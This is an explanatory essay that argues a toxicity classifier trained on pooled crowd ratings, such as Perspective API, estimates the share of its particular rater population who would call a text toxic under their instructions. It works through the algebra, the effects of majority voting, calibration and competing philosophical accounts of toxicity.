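# What a toxicity classifier trained on aggregated human ratings estimates

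## How rater judgements become a toxicity score

A toxicity classifier is a program that takes a piece of text, usually an online comment, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Some users take a higher number to mean that the comment is more toxic, others that more people would find it toxic, and people often conflate the two. To train a classifier, an organisation hires people to read a large collection of comments and answer a question about each one. It pools their answers into one label per comment, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its output comes close to the labels. News sites use the scores to sort comments for their moderators, social scientists use them to measure incivility, and developers of language models use them to filter training text and grade what their models write.

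The best-known classifier of this kind is Perspective API, a free web service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and they found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw plans to close the service after 31 December 2026 and will not provide direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

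Perspective's scores will remain in published findings after the service ends, and in an archive of 5.9 million scored texts that Hartmann and colleagues have released. Anyone who adopts a replacement still has to ask what its output measures and whose judgement it represents. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions. OpenAI offers a moderation service with a fixed list of categories, while "guard" models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma apply a policy that the user writes. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, users who ask about Perspective are told that customers now use a language model to sort posts to suit each community.

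### The comments and the people who rated them

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), a study based on interviews and technical documentation, reports that Jigsaw treats the training text for Perspective's main model as proprietary, but that it includes discussions between Wikipedia editors. The closest public view of the process is the Civil Comments dataset. Jigsaw's *Research* page says it contains about two million comments from the Civil Comments platform, which served news sites and shut down in 2017. The comments were posted on independent English-language sites from 2015 to 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023).

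*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how Jigsaw labelled 1.8 million of these comments under the guidelines it published for Perspective. About 8% were labelled toxic. For 450,000 comments, raters also recorded which identities the text mentioned, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. Jigsaw used earlier models to help pick some of those comments, so that raters would often see mentions of identity. The collection therefore reflects choices about which websites to draw on and which comments to show raters, made before anyone rated anything.

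One of the comments reads "haha you guys are a bunch of losers." It makes a convenient specimen to follow from here on.

Civil Comments raters were paid by the piece. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* puts their number at almost 9,000. Most comments had three to ten raters, but a few had far more, up to thousands.

Rieder and Skop report that at least ten workers from Crowdflower, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated each comment for the main Perspective model. These workers first had to pass a test on examples with "correct" answers. The checks continued during the work, at least for the Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw made public. According to Rob (2017), a blogger who quotes the original paper on that dataset, test questions made up 10% of the task, and workers could continue only as long as they kept getting them right.

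A later Jigsaw study, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), describes such screening in more detail. The researchers had 25,500 of the Civil Comments rated again, and asked an outside company for English speakers in the United States aged 18 to 35. Candidates answered 50 screening questions on toxicity and its subtypes and saw an explanation whenever they got one wrong. Those below 75% accuracy were excluded, and the company chose the most accurate of the rest.

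Screening of this sort is sensible because it removes people who click at random or misread the task, but it also removes people who understood the task and disagreed with the answer key. The designers decide the right answer to a screening question about toxicity, so the raters who pass lean towards the designers' view on whatever the test covered. Goyal and colleagues kept ambiguous examples about the groups they were studying out of the screening questions, because including them would have meant declaring one answer correct.

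The rater population is the group of people from whom the raters were effectively drawn, after recruitment and screening. It is much narrower than "internet users" and also narrower than "Crowdflower workers".

### What the raters had to decide

The raters saw each comment without the article it responded to or the comments around it. They chose one of four answers: "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". The instructions for Perspective's main model came with eight examples and a definition of toxicity.

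That definition differs from the one Jigsaw gives the public. According to Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". A comment must therefore meet both conditions. The raters' version, which Rieder and Skop reproduce, starts with the same adjectives but continues "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion", and adds the possibility that the user gives up on sharing their perspective. Under this wording, either condition is enough. Hartmann and colleagues point out the mismatch and conclude that Jigsaw trained the model on labels that do not correspond to the definition its users read.

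The rater instructions and the public definition differ on some ordinary comments. A regular on a football forum might call the referee an idiot in a thread where everyone is doing the same and nobody would leave over it. A rater following the instructions can mark that comment toxic because it is rude, but the public definition excludes it because it wouldn't make anyone leave. The two also differ on a courteous comment saying that people of a certain faith have no place in the country. Because some readers may leave over it, a rater who finds nothing rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in it can still mark it toxic under the instructions, but the public definition would exclude it. The "losers" comment can count as toxic under both, since it is plainly rude and might annoy someone enough to leave.

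Raters can judge whether a comment is rude from their own reaction, but to judge whether it would make "a user" leave, they have to predict how someone else would react. Two careful raters who feel the same way about a comment could therefore answer differently because they picture different users. Researchers also dispute whether toxic comments drive people away at all.

In a broad sense, the instructions include the question, the definition, the examples, the answer options, and the order and layout of the screens. Changing any of these may change the answers the same people give.

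### From many answers to one label

Civil Comments combines raters' answers into one label, the proportion who called the comment toxic. The "losers" comment has the label 0.893617 in *toxicy probability*, a third-party copy of the data, so roughly nine in ten raters called it toxic. The label is consistent with 42 raters out of 47 (or a multiple, such as 84 out of 94), which would make this one of the comments that went to more than the usual ten people.

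An aggregated label is a single label made from several raters' answers, and a proportion is only one way to make it. Suppose that ten people rate a comment: two choose "Very Toxic", two "Toxic", one "Hard to Say" and five "Not Toxic". If the label is the proportion who chose "Toxic" or "Very Toxic", it is 0.4. A majority vote labels the comment "not toxic", and the *Misclassification* paper applied this kind of conversion to Civil Comments for its own analysis. Goyal and colleagues instead coded the four answers as −2, −1, 0 and 1 and, in part of their analysis, counted a comment as toxic if the average fell below zero. Here the average is −0.1, so by this rule the same comment is toxic.

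In the text for *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, one of its public competitions, Jigsaw acknowledges that individuals "may have their own bar for toxicity" and that majority voting discards meaningful information. The company has also released individual raters' answers from Civil Comments, so other researchers can pool them differently.

### From labels to a score

Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its output for the text of each comment moves closer to that comment's label. Jigsaw's early work counted which words a comment contained, later versions represented each word as a long list of numbers that captures something of its meaning, and the most recent model handles many languages at once. Throughout these changes, the training inputs have included no information about the people whose ratings produced the labels.

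Some labels did not come from raters. Soon after the launch, outside researchers and activists found that harmless comments containing words like "gay" or "black" received high scores. According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw responded by adding Wikipedia articles containing such words to the training data. It labelled them all non-toxic without having crowd workers rate them, reasoning that the Wikipedia community had already checked them. Partner organisations also supply labelled comments, and users of the service can submit corrections to individual scores. Rieder and Skop could find out little about how Jigsaw combines these sources when it updates a model.

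The trained model can now score a text that no rater has ever seen. Jigsaw's documentation, which Rieder and Skop quote, explains the score as "how likely it is that a reader would perceive the comment" as having the attribute in question. An archived copy of the Perspective home page, Jigsaw's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, similarly speaks of the likelihood that "someone will perceive the text as toxic". VentureBeat spells out the idea with numbers: if seven raters in ten call a comment toxic, a model might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it so. (Whether Perspective's scores match real frequencies that neatly is a separate matter.)

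Jigsaw explains the score in terms of readers, not as a measure of how bad the comment is. Rieder and Skop stress that the score does not reflect severity. A mild insult that every rater recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half of them miss.

Everyday descriptions of the score tend to leave out the reader. The question "Is this comment toxic?" appears on that same archived page, next to the careful explanation. Google's technical description of the service, *commentanalyzer api*, offers a score for the "toxicity" of a comment without mentioning readers. Packt's *What is in the data?*, a textbook chapter on the Civil Comments competition, presents the label as the "degree of toxicity of a comment", with 1 as maximum toxicity. On that description, a label of 0.89 would mean that the "losers" comment is close to as toxic as a comment can be, which is absurd. The label records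 that most of the people who read the comment judged it toxic, which was a fairly easy judgement to make.

Websites and researchers usually need a yes or a no, so they pick a cut-off and treat everything above it as toxic. A plugin for Discourse let administrators set one threshold for warning users before they posted and another for flagging posts to moderators. In research a common choice is 0.7, which Hartmann and colleagues call ad hoc and often unreported. If the model returns about 0.89 for the "losers" comment, in line with its label, the comment counts as one of the "toxic texts" at a cut-off of 0.7 but not at 0.9. Either way, the result doesn't show that 42 people rated the comment toxic and five did not.

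### What nobody outside Jigsaw knows about the raters

If the score concerns readers, it would help to know which ones, but little information about Perspective's raters is public. Hartmann and colleagues say that the raters' demographics, the data sources and the labelling procedures are undocumented, and they have asked Jigsaw to release its annotation guidelines before the closure. Jigsaw also retrained the model without letting users keep a fixed version, so the raters behind the score may have changed from year to year. The service covers 18 languages, and some of the non-English data came from partners such as *Le Monde* and *El País*, so French and English scores may well reflect different kinds of people with different habits of judgement.

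The public datasets are better in this respect. *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, which covers more than 100,000 comments, includes some demographic data on each crowd worker. But a user of Perspective cannot assume that this data describes the raters behind the deployed model, because the model's full training data is unknown.

The *New York Times* gave Jigsaw 16 million comments with its moderators' decisions, and Jigsaw used them to train a Perspective model for an attribute called LIKELY_TO_REJECT. The score is a forecast of what that newspaper's moderators would do under its rules, not a measure of something a comment carries wherever it appears. The toxicity score comes from the same sort of procedure, with crowd workers in place of the moderators and Jigsaw's instructions in place of the newspaper's rules. This similarity alone doesn't prove that toxicity also depends on who the raters are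 and what instructions they follow, because the crowd workers may have been detecting something that any competent reader would find in the text.

The claim to be tested is that the score a toxicity classifier trained on aggregated labels gives a text estimates how the rater population behind those labels would judge the text under the instructions those raters followed. Under this claim, the score does not measure a property that the text has regardless of who reads it.

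## What the training procedure makes the score estimate

In statistics, a training procedure's estimand is what its scores would settle on with unlimited data, while its estimate is what it produces from the data at hand. A toxicity classifier's estimand depends on how the developers pool the raters' answers into labels and on the error formula, which measures how far the scores fall from those labels. Deriving the estimand takes a little algebra and doesn't require an opinion about what toxicity is.

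Take one text x and one set of instructions i. Each rater r has some probability of calling x toxic under those instructions, written P(toxic | x, r, i). For someone who would always answer "toxic" it is 1, and for someone who is torn it might be 0.5. The average of these probabilities over the rater population is the rater share:

q(x) = average over raters r of P(toxic | x, r, i)

Anyone who picks a rater at random from that population and asks about x will hear "toxic" with probability q(x).

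### Why the lowest error falls at the rater share

Code the answer "toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and suppose the model gives the text a score of s. Under squared error, a common choice in training, the penalty is (1 − s)² when the rater says "toxic" and s² when the rater says "not toxic". The first happens with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, so the expected penalty is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q)

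The term q(1 − q) comes from disagreement among the answers and does not depend on s. The term (s − q)² is zero when s equals q and positive otherwise, so the best score is q, the rater share.

Cross-entropy, the other common choice, penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. The penalty is −log s for a "toxic" answer and −log(1 − s) for a "not toxic" one, so the expected penalty is −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s). Its slope with respect to s is (s − q) / (s(1 − s)), which is negative when s is below q and positive when s is above q, so the expected penalty is again lowest at s = q.

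The target is still q when the label is the proportion of raters who answered "toxic", as in Civil Comments, because the expected value of that proportion is q for any number of raters. With m raters drawn independently, the expected squared error is (s − q)² + q(1 − q)/m, which is still lowest at s = q and has a smaller noise term than with one rater. The expected cross-entropy is the same as with one rater.

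The error formula does matter, though. Had the developers used the plain distance between score and answer, the expected penalty on single answers would be q + s(1 − 2q). That is lowest at s = 0 whenever q is below one half, so a model trained this way would learn which answer is more common and forget by how much. (Learning from pairwise comparisons, where raters pick the worse of two comments, has a different target again.)

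### A comment that divides its raters

Consider an invented comment, "Of course you people are upset again." Most raters hear ordinary grumbling, while some have had "you people" aimed at them before and hear an insult. Let group A make up 80% of the rater population and call the comment toxic with probability 0.25. Group B makes up the other 20% and calls it toxic with probability 0.90. Then

q = 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.38

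A score of 0.38 gives an expected squared error of about 0.24. Using group A's figure of 0.25 as the score would raise the error slightly, to about 0.25, and using group B's figure of 0.90 would raise it to about 0.51. Training therefore favours 0.38, which matches neither group's figure.

Now suppose the company recruits its raters elsewhere and gets equal numbers from each group. The rater share becomes 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.575, although the text, the instructions and everyone's opinion of the comment stay the same. A website that flags everything above 0.5 would flag the comment under the new recruitment but not under the old.

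The score also doesn't show how the two groups differ. A second, sarcastic comment that every rater in both groups would call toxic with probability 0.38 also has a best score of 0.38. A moderator might want to treat the two comments very differently, since the first offends nearly everyone in one group and the second is borderline for everyone. Hiring more raters doesn't help distinguish them, because if the developers draw five raters at random, the chance of getting any particular number of "toxic" answers is the same for both comments. To tell the comments apart, the developers would need to record which group each rater belongs to or ask the same people repeatedly.

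Graded answers recover some of the lost information. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an "opposition index" that runs from 0, when no raters choose opposite ends of the scale, to 1, when half choose each end. One of their examples is a tweet joking that April Fools' Day must please Donald Trump because fake news is acceptable. Three raters said it was offensive and three said it was not. The average is the same as if all six had answered "maybe", but the index is 1 instead of 0.

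Such disagreement was hard to predict from the text alone. Zhang and Çöltekin trained models on three datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language to predict how widely each item's ratings would spread. The best rank correlations between predicted and actual spread ranged from about 0.31 to 0.45 (1 would be a perfect ordering). Items with strongly opposed ratings were harder to predict, and the models often underestimated how opposed those ratings were. Even a perfect prediction of the index would not show whether opposed answers came from opposed groups. With yes-or-no answers, the index is 0.76 both for the comment that divides the groups and for the one that everybody finds borderline.

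### What majority voting changes

Many developers turn the answers into a single yes or no by majority vote before training. The algebra for the best score still holds, but the label in it is now the outcome of a vote. The best score becomes the probability that most of the m raters say "toxic":

P(Binomial(m, q) > m/2)

Here Binomial(m, q) is the number of "toxic" answers among m independently drawn raters, with m odd so that there are no ties. For the divided comment, with q = 0.38 and five raters, the chances of exactly three, four and five "toxic" answers are about 0.211, 0.065 and 0.008, so the chance of a "toxic" majority is about 28%. With equal groups, q = 0.575 and that chance is about 64%.

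| Rater population | Rater share | Majority of 3 says "toxic" | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 0.25 | 16% | 10% | 3% |
| 80% A, 20% B | 0.38 | 32% | 28% | 20% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.575 | 61% | 64% | 70% |
| Group B only | 0.90 | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Voting moves scores away from one half, and more raters move them further. If a developer averages the answers, adding raters brings the label closer to 0.38, but if the developer takes a vote, adding raters makes a "not toxic" label more likely, even though nine in ten members of group B would object to the comment. Under voting, what the score estimates therefore depends on the number of raters per comment, so a collection with three raters on some comments and eleven on others has no single estimand of this kind.

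How the company picks raters also affects the majority label. Suppose it always assigns four raters from group A and one from group B. The expected average is still 0.38, but the chance of a "toxic" majority drops from 28% to 24%, because the raters never include more than one person from group B.

The difference matters less for a comment on which raters largely agree. If the "losers" comment's label of 0.89 is the share of raters who call it toxic, a majority of five raters would call it toxic about 99% of the time. A moderator would draw roughly the same conclusion from either number.

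Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyze how voting affects a whole classifier. In their model, each item is a list of numbers, and every labeler combines those numbers into a total using the same weights. A total of zero means an even chance of either answer, and a positive total makes "yes" more likely than "no". The direction of the weights determines which items fall on which side of the 50% line, and their scale determines how fast the probability of "yes" approaches 0 or 1 as an item moves away from that line.

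With normally distributed features and a standard logistic curve, training on every individual answer recovers both the direction and the scale. Training on majority votes recovers the direction but makes the scale too large by a factor that grows like the square root of m. The table shows roughly the same effect. In every row, a vote of five multiplies the log-odds of the rater share (the logarithm of the chance of "toxic" divided by the chance of "not toxic") by between 1.9 and 2.2, and the square root of 5 is about 2.2. A classifier trained on majority votes therefore gets the yes-or-no answer right but overstates how lopsided opinion is. Its scores are not calibrated, meaning they don't match observed frequencies. For example, the proportion of "toxic" judgements on texts scored 0.3 is not 30%.

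Training on majority votes also discards information from the individual labels. In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, the variance of the estimated direction shrinks in proportion to 1/m when the model is trained on all the answers, where m is the number of raters per item, but only in proportion to 1/√m when it is trained on votes. A vote adds little information when its outcome is nearly certain. Only items with a share within about 1/√m of one half remain informative, and these become rarer as m grows. The loss is greatest where most items are easy, and it nearly disappears where each label is almost equally likely to go either way.

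Majority voting still has an advantage when the developer models the labelers incorrectly. Suppose the labelers follow different curves, some far more consistent than others, and the developer fits a single curve that doesn't match their average. If the developer trains on every answer, extra answers per item stop improving the estimated direction, because the error from the wrong curve remains. The estimate from majority votes keeps improving at its slower rate, but its scale stays inflated. Cheng and colleagues see this as practical support for cleaning labels when nobody can model the labelers correctly. In their experiments on two real datasets and a large semi-synthetic one, however, the classifiers trained on votes were less accurate and worse calibrated.

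The shared weights are a strong assumption, and probably a wrong one for toxicity. Labelers in this model can differ in how consistent they are, but on any given item they all lean the same way or are all evenly split, so one group cannot be at 0.25 and another at 0.90. Voting in the model removes noise around a shared verdict, whereas in the divided example it removes group B's verdict. Replacing the model's labelers can change the scale but never the direction, whereas moving from an 80/20 to an equal mix in the divided example moves the comment across the 50% line. Cheng and colleagues call their model stylised and say that the shared weights make their analysis possible. Dawid and Skene's older model, which estimates how reliable each rater is, also assumes one true label per item. Cheng and colleagues' result that voting preserves the direction should reassure developers only where different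 groups of raters would draw the line in the same place.

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, propose training language models to report how much annotators disagree. They argue that training on majority labels makes models overconfident about texts that readers disagree about. Their model gives a label, a rationale and a confidence level, and is rewarded for bringing the confidence close to the proportion of annotators who chose that label. They report better agreement with the annotators' split on tests of sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, without a loss in accuracy. The reward uses the absolute difference between confidence and proportion, so its target is the median of the observed proportions. With five raters and a true share of 0.38, that median would be 0.40, which is close enough for most purposes.

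### When a trained model reaches the rater share

The derivation assumes that the model can set each text's score independently and sees unlimited ratings for each text. In Civil Comments, however, most comments appear only once and have three to ten raters. For a comment with a share of 0.38, the average of ten answers has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a label of 0.2 or 0.5 would not be unusual. The model can get closer to 0.38 only by learning from similar comments. The training data has many of these for common insults but may have almost none for a new slur or an in-joke, in which case the score is mostly a guess based on resemblance to other comments.

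The model must also be flexible enough to distinguish texts that raters judge differently. A model that only counts words, like the ones in Jigsaw's early work, gives the same score to "he's smart, you're an idiot" and "you're smart, he's an idiot". If 70% of raters call the first toxic and 50% the second, and both are equally common in the training data, the best score such a model can give them is 0.60. If the first were much more common, the shared score would move towards 0.70. When a model cannot match the share of raters who call each comment toxic, its scores also depend on which comments were collected.

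Finally, the developers must assign raters independently of the text. Suppose they send comments about religion to a pool with equal numbers from both groups, and everything else to the 80/20 pool. Comments that divide the groups would then get higher labels if they mentioned religion, only because different people rated them, and the model would learn to raise the score when a comment mentions a faith. Letting raters skip comments that upset them causes a similar problem, since the people most likely to call those comments toxic are the ones who skip them. Some labels also aren't based on a share of raters, such as the ones Jigsaw itself gave to the Wikipedia articles it added.

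Given enough data, a flexible model and independent assignment, the score converges to q(x) for the kinds of text in the training data. This holds even if raters disagree with one another or are wrong.

### Error for a different group of readers

A website usually cares about its own users, whom the developers probably never asked. Call the rater population R and the target population, the people whose judgement matters where the classifier is used, T. For any text the error then splits in two:

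score − q_T = (score − q_R) + (q_R − q_T)

The difference between the score and q_R is estimation error, which arises because the model predicts its own raters' answers imperfectly. The population gap between q_R and q_T would remain even if those predictions were perfect.

In the divided-comment example, the raters are drawn 80/20 from the two groups, but suppose a forum has equal numbers from each. A model trained on limited data gives the comment 0.41, which is too low for the forum by 0.165. This combines an estimation error of +0.03 with a population gap of −0.195. The developers then collect ten times as many labels from the same kind of raters, and the score settles at 0.38. It now estimates the raters' judgement more accurately, but it is too low for the forum by the full 0.195 because the estimation error no longer offsets part of the population gap.

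More data from R can reduce only the estimation error, not the population gap. The usual test of a classifier doesn't measure that gap either, because developers normally check the scores against held-back comments labelled by the same raters under the same instructions. A model can therefore do very well on the test whatever the size of the gap. The gap also includes any difference between how the forum's users would understand "toxic" and how the raters' instructions define it.

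The forum can't correct the scores afterwards from the pooled scores alone. If the developers had kept the groups separate, the forum could weight 0.25 and 0.90 equally to get 0.575. But the comment that everyone finds borderline also has a pooled score of 0.38, and its share on the forum would still be 0.38. No rule that turns one score into another can map 0.38 to 0.575 for one comment and to 0.38 for the other.

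The derivation shows that the classifier estimates its raters' judgement, but only data can show whether other people judge differently and how large the population gap is. If any competent reader recognises toxicity, then q_R and q_T are the same and it makes no difference whom the developers hire.

### Whether a Perspective score is a share of raters

Perspective's developers have described its score in several ways. Jigsaw's archived home page describes it as how likely someone is to perceive a text as toxic, which is close to the rater share. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, which looks back on the service, also describes predicting how others are likely to perceive a comment. But elsewhere Jigsaw has referred to the "perceived impact" a text may have in a conversation. An early page by Conversation AI, the research initiative behind Perspective's models, describes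 scoring a text by its similarity to comments that people have called toxic. Under that description, a score of 0.7 would not mean that seven in ten readers would find the text toxic, because a similarity is not a probability.

The interpretation that spread treats the score as a probability. For example, Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, which documents a commenting system that used Perspective, gives the default threshold as "0.8 or 80%" and tells moderators they will see a "Toxic Probability Score".

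Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading. They report that Jigsaw's technical documentation describes scores normalised against a dataset of half toxic and half non-toxic comments, unlike any real comment section. On their account, the score reflects the model's confidence under an assumed even split, not the prevalence or severity of toxicity or the level of agreement among annotators.

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) had earlier described the same step as having a different purpose. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, they cite Jigsaw's documentation page on score normalisation and say that Jigsaw calibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from a model's raw output to the frequencies observed in some set of labelled texts. They understood the main aim to be keeping a threshold of 0.8 useful as a cut-off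 for moderators each time Jigsaw updated the model. The full details are unpublished.

These two accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that Jigsaw first trained a model on its raters' answers and then rescaled its output. To illustrate how much a balanced dataset could change the scores, suppose that 8% of all judgements in some stream of comments are "toxic", about the proportion of Civil Comments labelled that way. Adding "toxic" cases until they make up half multiplies the odds of "toxic" by 92/8, or 11.5, at every point on the scale. The divided comment's share of 0.38 corresponds to odds of about 0.61, which rise to about 7, giving a score of 0.88. Conversely, a score of 0.7 on the balanced scale corresponds to a share of only 0.17 in the original stream. Jigsaw's actual procedure may differ, but a distortion of this kind would be far too big to ignore.

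Choosing texts in this way biases the calibration because the choice depends on the labels. Picking more of the texts that raters had already called toxic raises the apparent chance, at every score, that a rater calls a text toxic. If Jigsaw had picked its calibration texts by topic or website instead, the chance that a rater calls a given text toxic would have stayed the same.

Vidgen and colleagues also compared Perspective scores with human judgements. Five trained annotators each judged 1,000 tweets aimed at candidates in the 2017 British general election, spread evenly over the range of scores. If the scores had matched these annotators' judgements, each annotator would have marked about 500 tweets as toxic on average. They actually marked between 12 and 103. Among tweets with a score of about 0.7, the estimated probability that a majority of the five would say "toxic" was about 0.2.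 Taking a majority cannot explain that result, because if 70% of such annotators found a tweet toxic, a majority of five would do so about 84% of the time.

The ordering was much more accurate. Given one tweet that the majority called toxic and one that it didn't, Perspective gave the toxic one the higher score about 90% of the time.

The mismatch combines Perspective's error in estimating its own raters' judgments with the effects of a different population, different instructions and any effect of the normalisation, and the study can't separate them. The annotators were aged 18 to 30, university educated and from various European countries, and each had done at least eight weeks of annotation or training. They also worked from the public definition, which is stricter than the instructions Perspective's raters followed and would by itself lower the counts. The tweets may also have differed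 from the training comments. Even among the five annotators, who shared a definition and similar training, the one who chose "toxic" most often did so more than eight times as often as the one who chose it least.

Hartmann and colleagues are right that a Perspective score of 0.7 should not be read as seven in ten of any known group of people. Jigsaw's home page used probability language that the documented procedure could not justify. But normalisation applies a never-decreasing curve, which preserves the order of the scores apart from ties, so it gives no reason to think that the model learned anything other than its raters' judgements. Perspective's ranking of comments is still based on an estimate of the rater share, though outsiders cannot reverse the normalisation without new labels.

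New labels can be used to partly correct a classifier's scores. Vidgen and colleagues fitted a curve that maps Perspective's scores to their annotators' majority verdicts. On held-out tweets, this reduced the average squared difference between score and verdict from 0.25 to 0.06. The corrected score estimates the share of tweets with the same original score that a majority of those annotators would label "toxic". It can still be far off for a tweet that different groups of readers judge differently.

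## Four accounts of what the score is about

Knowing that a toxicity score estimates a share of raters doesn't settle what the raters' answers are evidence of. The derivation of the rater share would work for any yes-or-no question. If radiologists labeled X-rays "fracture" or "no fracture", a model trained on their answers would also estimate the share who said "fracture". A hospital would treat that share as evidence about the bone, because the bone is broken or intact whatever the radiologists answer.

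Researchers have offered four accounts of what the score is about. Toxicity may be a property of the comment, regardless of who reads it, which raters detect with some mistakes. Raters may instead be giving a judgement that holds for people like them but not necessarily for others. They may be applying a rule that someone wrote. Or their answers may be evidence of something else, such as damage to a conversation, which researchers have to check by other means. The accounts differ most over comments that divide the raters, because they have different implications for who, if anyone, has made a mistake.

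### A true label behind unreliable raters

Medical records contain errors, and often nobody has the true answer to check them against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. Their model assumes that every item has one true category. Each observer has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each answer for each true category. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software version aimed at crowd work, defines the entries of worker w's matrix as

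e_w(k, c) = P(worker w answers k | the true label is c)

With only two categories, each rater's matrix is determined by how often the rater says "toxic" when the comment is toxic and how often when it isn't. The algorithm uses its current estimates of the matrices to calculate how likely each comment is to be truly toxic, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the matrices. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

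This is an attractive way to treat toxicity labels because some raters click through the task, miss sarcasm or don't recognise a slur. A majority vote counts these raters the same as everyone else, whereas this method gives them less weight without needing to know the correct labels. It can even use the ratings of someone who is reliably wrong. The account also fits how people argue about comments, since each side usually thinks the other has missed something.

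Some of the disagreement among toxicity raters is error. In *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) distinguish between disagreement that shrinks when raters get more context, expertise or time and disagreement that remains. They point out that developers want to model the chance that an average reader would find a comment toxic, but end up modelling the chance that a hurried rater does.

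The method works poorly when a minority of raters consistently notices something that the others don't. Suppose ten people label 100 comments. Eight belong to group A and two to group B, the groups from the divided-comment example, but this time the members of each group always agree. All ten people call 20 plain insults toxic and 60 harmless comments not toxic. The remaining 20 comments resemble "Of course you people are upset again", and only group B calls them toxic.

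If the algorithm starts from the majority verdicts, 20 comments are toxic and 80 are not. Group A's members match those verdicts every time. Group B's members say "toxic" on 20 of the 80 "not toxic" comments, so each gets a false-alarm rate of 25%. When the algorithm recomputes the verdicts, group A's apparently perfect record settles all the disputed comments, and nothing changes from then on. Recruiting eight people from group B and two from group A reverses the result:

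| Raters | Comments labelled toxic | Estimated errors, group A | Estimated errors, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from A, 2 from B | 20 | None | False alarms on 25% of non-toxic comments |
| 2 from A, 8 from B | 40 | Misses 50% of toxic comments | None |

Each person's opinion of each comment is the same in both rows. The people with the high error rates are the ones who are outnumbered.

A developer who kept the individual answers could notice that they don't fit the model's assumption that, once the true label is fixed, raters make mistakes independently of one another. Two raters with independent false-alarm rates of 25% would both flag the same non-toxic comment about 5 times in 80. In the first row they do so 20 times, always on the same kind of comment, which suggests a shared criterion rather than carelessness. This pattern doesn't show that the criterion is right, because raters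 can also share a misunderstanding.

Missing context doesn't explain all such disagreement. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), native speakers of six languages labelled what just under 3,000 Reddit comments implied, and they could see the preceding comments. The researchers examined apparent disagreements and found that many reflected defensible alternative readings.

The true-label account works well enough for accidental rating errors, and for comments like "haha you guys are a bunch of losers" that nearly everyone judges the same way. For a disputed comment, it needs an independent way to find out who is right. A radiologist can order a better scan, but toxicity has no obvious equivalent, and the algorithm uses agreement with the other raters instead.

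### A judgement relative to a group of readers

Perspectivists give up the assumption of a single true label. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) associates this position with Basile and colleagues and describes it as treating disagreement as a reflection of coherent underlying perspectives. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) credits the perspectivist paradigm to Cabitza and colleagues. Aroyo and Welty's related idea of "crowd truth" is to compare a model with the whole distribution of answers. Zhang and colleagues cite Aroyo and Welty when they suggest that toxicity may have no correct label, in which case the proportion of raters who call a comment toxic is not a noisy estimate of something else.

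Annotators also disagree about subjects that aren't emotive. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Plank and colleagues that found disagreement even in labelling words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

The best argument for perspectivism is that the minority may know something the majority doesn't. Group B has experience with "you people" that group A lacks, and that experience is evidence about how the phrase works. A method that gives group B's raters less weight for disagreeing with group A discards that evidence. Perspectivism also fits the estimand without further assumptions, because the rater share already refers to a population.

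Toxicity can still be a property of the text, one defined by how people respond to it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Response-Dependence Theories*, Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989 for concepts such as red, and Philip Pettit and others took up the idea. On this account, something is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) gives the general scheme, in which an attribute is a disposition to produce a certain response in certain beings under certain conditions. For toxicity, the response is the answer "toxic", the beings are the members of some group G, and the conditions include the instructions.

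A comment can have this property before any member of G has read it, just as a tomato in a closed fridge is still red. A classifier's prediction about a new comment can therefore be right or wrong, and a developer can check it by asking members of G. The claim that toxicity is "not a property of the text" should read "not a property that the text has independently of readers".

Toxicity differs from colour because people often disagree about which readers should count. They mostly agree about what counts as normal eyesight and normal light, so nobody needs to say "red for humans in daylight". A developer can't settle the disagreement about readers by defining a toxic comment as one that any competent reader would call toxic, if "competent" means "able to recognise toxicity correctly". That definition is true whatever toxicity turns out to be, and a similar definition of "square" would make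 squareness depend on observers. Screening raters against an answer key is close to circular in the same way when the developer treats the people who pass as the competent readers.

The date also matters. Suppose a word was harmless in 2016 and has since become a slur. A comment containing it is toxic relative to readers now but not relative to readers in 2016. A classifier trained on labels from 2016 still estimates the judgement of readers in 2016. Zhang and colleagues note that even the same rater may answer differently when asked again after a long time.

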